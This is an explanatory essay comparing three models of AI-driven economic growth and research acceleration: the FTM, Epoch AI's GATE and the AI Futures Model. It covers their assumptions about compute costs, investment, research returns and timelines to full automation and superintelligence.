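The planner knows in advance how much compute every task will take to automate. It can see in 2025 that a chip factory will pay off in the 2030s, so the model doesn't need a wake-up switch. To find the best plan, the software starts with a guess for 160 years of decisions and keeps adjusting it until it can't find an improvement.

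GATE assumes that 10% of labour tasks are already automated in 2025. The share starts rising about 6 orders of magnitude below the AGI requirement, and it rises linearly by about 15 percentage points per order of magnitude. GATE's tasks include physical work, which Davidson leaves out of his scale.

GATE sets the AGI requirement at 10^36.5 effective FLOP, based on Cotra's estimate. But that estimate is relative to 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures efficiency relative to 2025. GATE therefore leaves out five years of algorithmic progress, which would be worth 2.4 orders of magnitude at a threefold improvement each year. GATE also lets AI use up to 100,000 times more compute per task, which happens to offset the omission because it can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. In the model, a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP is thus enough for full automation.

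The compute needed to run AI also varies by task. Replacing one worker takes 10^15 effective FLOP a year on the easiest tasks and 10^24 on the hardest. The compute available in GATE for running AI in 2025 could support ten trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks but only ten thousand on the hardest.

### Growth under the default settings

In the default results that Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux*, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth exceeds 20% a year once AI has automated about 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. With the median inputs, AGI arrives in 2034.

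Potlogea and Ho were surprised that the remaining human tasks didn't hold growth back more. GATE represents this bottleneck with the same CES formula as the FTM and sets ρ to −0.65. If AI automates 30% of tasks and displaced workers move to the other 70%, the economy's total labour input can rise at most 2.5-fold. With the stock of machines and buildings fixed, output can rise by at most 80%, which is already very fast growth if spread over a few years.

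Automated tasks need so little compute to run in GATE that the economy gets close to this maximum quickly. By GATE's formula, a task at the 30% mark needs about 5e17 FLOP per worker per year, or 1.6e10 FLOP per second, which is about one sixty-thousandth of Davidson's figure for the human brain. The compute available in 2025 could run 20 billion such workers, more than five times the world's labour force. GATE bases its estimate for the easiest tasks on early software for recognising printed characters, and assumes that the compute needed rises smoothly from there to slightly above brain level. If a task at the 30% mark needs a large language model, GATE greatly underestimates the compute needed for early automation.

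### What slows the planner down

The planner can't buy unlimited chips at a fixed price. GATE's formula makes each unit of computing capacity more expensive when the planner tries to add a lot at once. With the default settings, it gives these costs:

| Capacity added in a year, compared with the existing stock | Cost compared with the normal price |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
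| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

The first row is what it takes to replace the chips that wear out each year, and it seems odd that this alone more than doubles the price. Further down, where purchases are large compared with the existing stock, sixteen times as much money buys only a little over twice as much capacity.

Davidson represents the same shortage of factories by limiting growth in chip purchases to 22% a year. GATE has no such limit, and its planner pays the higher price if the chips are worth it, which they nearly always are with the default settings. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value. Potlogea and Ho put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter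 of world output.

GATE has optional settings that make the planner less well informed. One makes the planner underestimate the returns to research by a fixed factor, to represent companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The planner never corrects this estimate, even when research keeps going better than expected. Potlogea and Ho found that this setting hardly changes investment in 2025, which makes sense because it doesn't change the returns on chips. In reality, a company that can't charge enough for its AI also can't capture all the benefits of its data centres, but GATE has no setting for this.

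Doubt about AI itself has a larger effect on investment. Potlogea and Ho had the planner believe there was a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, while still underestimating research returns. Investment in 2025 fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

In this version, the pessimistic and optimistic possibilities look identical until AI reaches the 30% mark. Once AI passes it, the planner knows that full automation is coming and no longer has a reason to hold back. Investment should then jump, much as it would at a wake-up point. But the planner is responding to evidence about what AI will do next, whereas Davidson's investors respond to what AI can already do.

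A third setting stops workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. At 30% automation, this lowers the maximum gain in total labour from 2.5 times to 1.7 times. With all three settings on, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around full automation.

### The distance from real investment

Even with doubt included, GATE's planner invests about $16 trillion in 2025, roughly 40 times the large technology firms' capital spending that year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that by June 2026 the AI boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP, which is a big change for one kind of investment but far less than a 50-fold increase.

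Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. They mention fear of future regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and people's tendency to assume that things will stay normal. They also accept that investors may see something important that GATE leaves out. They still conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but add that one should weigh this against the harm AI might do.

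Investors' actual behaviour is between the two models. Spending has risen well ahead of revenue, as in GATE, but far less than the planner would choose. Davidson's switch is meant to represent this shortfall.

The 23% growth figure has drawn similar disbelief. It astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. Sceptics object that GATE leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the robots that physical work requires, and companies with enough market power to restrict supply. Some AI researchers have the opposite complaint. GATE models research as spending and doesn't track AI researchers separately, so software can't improve explosively unless the whole economy grows explosively too. The model also leaves out technological progress outside AI.

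Epoch AI says in its documentation that the results are not its forecasts and recommends using them only to study the general dynamics. It also warns that the search for the best plan sometimes fails, and suggests changing an input slightly to see whether a surprising result survives. The $25 trillion figure is therefore best read as what perfect foresight would justify if GATE's other assumptions were true.

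### Milestones that start with coding

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In April 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind that scenario. It models research at a leading AI company and leaves out the rest of the economy.

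| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the coders at the company, using 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, making all human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
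| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The fourth milestone is closest to Davidson's AGI but requires more ability, because Davidson's AGI only has to match a human professional. The group says its translation from research ability to general ability is very rough.

The model uses METR's time horizon, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model relates past horizons to effective compute and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder.

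Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI needs to be an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo isn't sure whether succeeding 80% of the time at one-month tasks would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The shape of the trend is also uncertain. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of any length, its horizon must become infinite, so the group prefers a curve on which each doubling takes less additional effective compute than the one before. In a research note published by METR, Thomas Kwa points out that changing the input that controls this effect can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

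### Compute, experiments and taste

The company's compute and staff follow paths that the modellers set in advance. In Kwa's own simpler model, which approximates the compute path, growth slows from a doubling each year around 2030 to 25% a year by 2058. Investment doesn't depend on how impressive each new AI is.

AI can still speed up its own development by helping with research. The model multiplies the number of experiments the company can run by its "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The product determines how fast algorithms improve, with diminishing returns as in the FTM.

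Coding help lets the company run more experiments, but the coding tasks humans still do and the supply of chips both limit the gain. For substitution between coding tasks, Kwa gives a ρ of −2. By the CES formula, automating half of the coding can then multiply coding output by at most 2.8, compared with 8 at the value Davidson uses for research. For substitution between coders and computation, the model's middle estimate is a ρ of −0.15 (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87), which is slightly too low for unlimited coders to make up for a fixed supply of chips.

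Once the Automated Coder exists, further improvements in coding help less and less. The pace of progress then depends mainly on how good AI's research taste is and how fast it improves. A company with excellent taste can make more progress from the same number of experiments, whereas more coders would only add to the experiments waiting for chips.

Once AI does all the research, its taste might improve so quickly that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. It doesn't happen with the group's median inputs, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. This corresponds to returns to research, r, of about 0.79 under the formula in the group's earlier model, which is below the threshold of 1. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling is faster than the last.

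Growing compute can still bring AI to superintelligence when taste alone isn't enough. The group's model leaves out AI that designs better chips, builds more of them or makes the economy richer, all of which would increase the supply of compute. The group therefore thinks the model underestimates the probability that takeoff lasts less than ten years.

### The forecasts and their conditions

Lifland's inputs give a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. His own forecast is later, mid-2032, mainly because the model may contain unknown mistakes and doesn't treat data as a separate bottleneck. He gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive until after 2085.

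In the simulations with his inputs, superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within one year 26% of the time and within three years 43% of the time. His own probabilities are higher, at 30% and 60%. He raises the three-year figure more because AI would have more time to improve chips and expand production.

Kokotajlo's inputs put the Automated Coder around 2029. If time horizons grow only exponentially with effective compute, the date moves to 2034. With the faster recent trend, in which horizons double about every four months, the date is 2030. He expected that trend to slow, because companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning and couldn't keep doing so once it made up most of their training compute.

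These forecasts date from December 2025, and in January 2026 the group corrected an error that had made some of its published dates slightly too early. The forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They also depend heavily on METR's measurements of time horizons, which are becoming less useful. Kokotajlo worried that METR might have to give up these measurements by 2027, because longer tasks cost much more to create and test. In May 2026, METR said its measurements above 16 hours were already unreliable.

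Kwa built his simpler model partly to avoid relying on time horizons. It has 8 inputs instead of 33 and assumes AI never fully automates research. He estimates AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026 and projects further automation from effective compute. His median for 99% automation is 2032, and the model gives a date after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns to research diminish steeply.

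He takes this agreement as evidence that the AI Futures Project's conclusions still hold in a simpler model. But his model also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029, whatever investors think of AI, so we can't use either model to check the other on the question that the wake-up switch was meant to answer.

### Three models side by side

| | FTM | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
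| What starts the acceleration | AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks | Nothing in particular; investment is high from the first year | AI's growing help with coding, then with research taste |
| Distance to AGI | 1e36 FLOP, based on brains; 4 OOMs from 20% of tasks | 10^36.5 FLOP, based on brains; about 6 OOMs from 10% of tasks | Time horizons up to the Automated Coder, then research taste |
| What determines spending | Fixed growth rates that rise at wake-up | A planner who knows the future returns | Paths for compute and staff set in advance |
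| Returns to research | r of 1.25 for software and about 5 for chips; AI adds research labour | About 0.44 for software and 1.8 for chips, per doubling of spending | Experiments multiplied by taste; each doubling takes 20% longer from taste alone |
| Time to full automation | About 5 years from 20% of tasks; AGI in the early 2040s | AGI in 2034, nine years after the start | Automated Coder in late 2030; superintelligence within three years in 43% of runs |

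The entries in the last row aren't directly comparable. GATE's date includes physical work, and the AI Futures Model measures from when AI can replace coders rather than when it can do a fifth of all cognitive work.

GATE's and Davidson's estimates of returns to research come largely from the same kind of evidence. GATE's look much worse because it assumes that doubling research spending increases actual research by only about 27%, since good researchers are scarce. It then applies returns close to Davidson's to that smaller increase.

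Most of the disagreement about dates comes from the models' inputs. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, the FTM reaches AGI around 2030, earlier than GATE's 2034. GATE also starts with software efficiency growing by 70% a year, more than twice the rate Davidson expected even after wake-up. So the fact that GATE's date is earlier than the FTM's original one is poor evidence that perfect foresight brings AGI sooner.

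A model's structure can also affect the dates it forecasts. The group's new model puts a milestone called the superhuman coder, which is more demanding than the Automated Coder, five years later than its *AI 2027* model did. The group attributes about one year of this delay to new estimates of individual inputs, another to slower growth in compute and staff, and another to modelling the compute that experiments need. The remaining two years come from giving early AI help a smaller effect, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug.

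Some behaviour is possible in only one of the models, whatever inputs a user chooses. Investors in the FTM can't anticipate a breakthrough, GATE can't produce a software explosion in a slow economy, and budgets in the AI Futures Model don't respond to AI's success or failure. A user can enter a spending boom into that model, but must then choose when investors wake up.

### What would tell them apart

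The investment side is easiest to test when AI surprises people. Suppose a new system shows that much more automation is possible, but firms can't use it profitably yet. In GATE with investor doubt, orders for chips should rise as soon as the evidence arrives. In the FTM, they should keep growing at the old rate until AI reaches 6%, and in the AI Futures Model they shouldn't react. This test would need figures for new orders, because chips delivered this year reflect earlier decisions.

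Prices would also help test GATE's assumptions about factories. If they are right, a rush to expand should make each unit of computing capacity much more expensive. If capacity doubles in a year at close to the normal price, GATE's adjustment costs are too high.

On the research side, Kokotajlo would like a careful study every six months of how much AI speeds up coding. These studies would be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons, but choosing between the models would also require measuring whether algorithms improve faster as a result. If coding became ten times as fast but algorithms kept improving at nearly the same rate, the likely reason would be a shortage of experiments or of good ideas for them, as in the AI Futures Model.

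An AI company could distinguish between those two explanations by giving every team the same number of chips and letting AI choose the experiments for some of them. If those teams made much faster progress, better taste in experiments would make up for the shortage of compute. GATE can't represent such a result, because research in the model improves only when someone spends more money on it.
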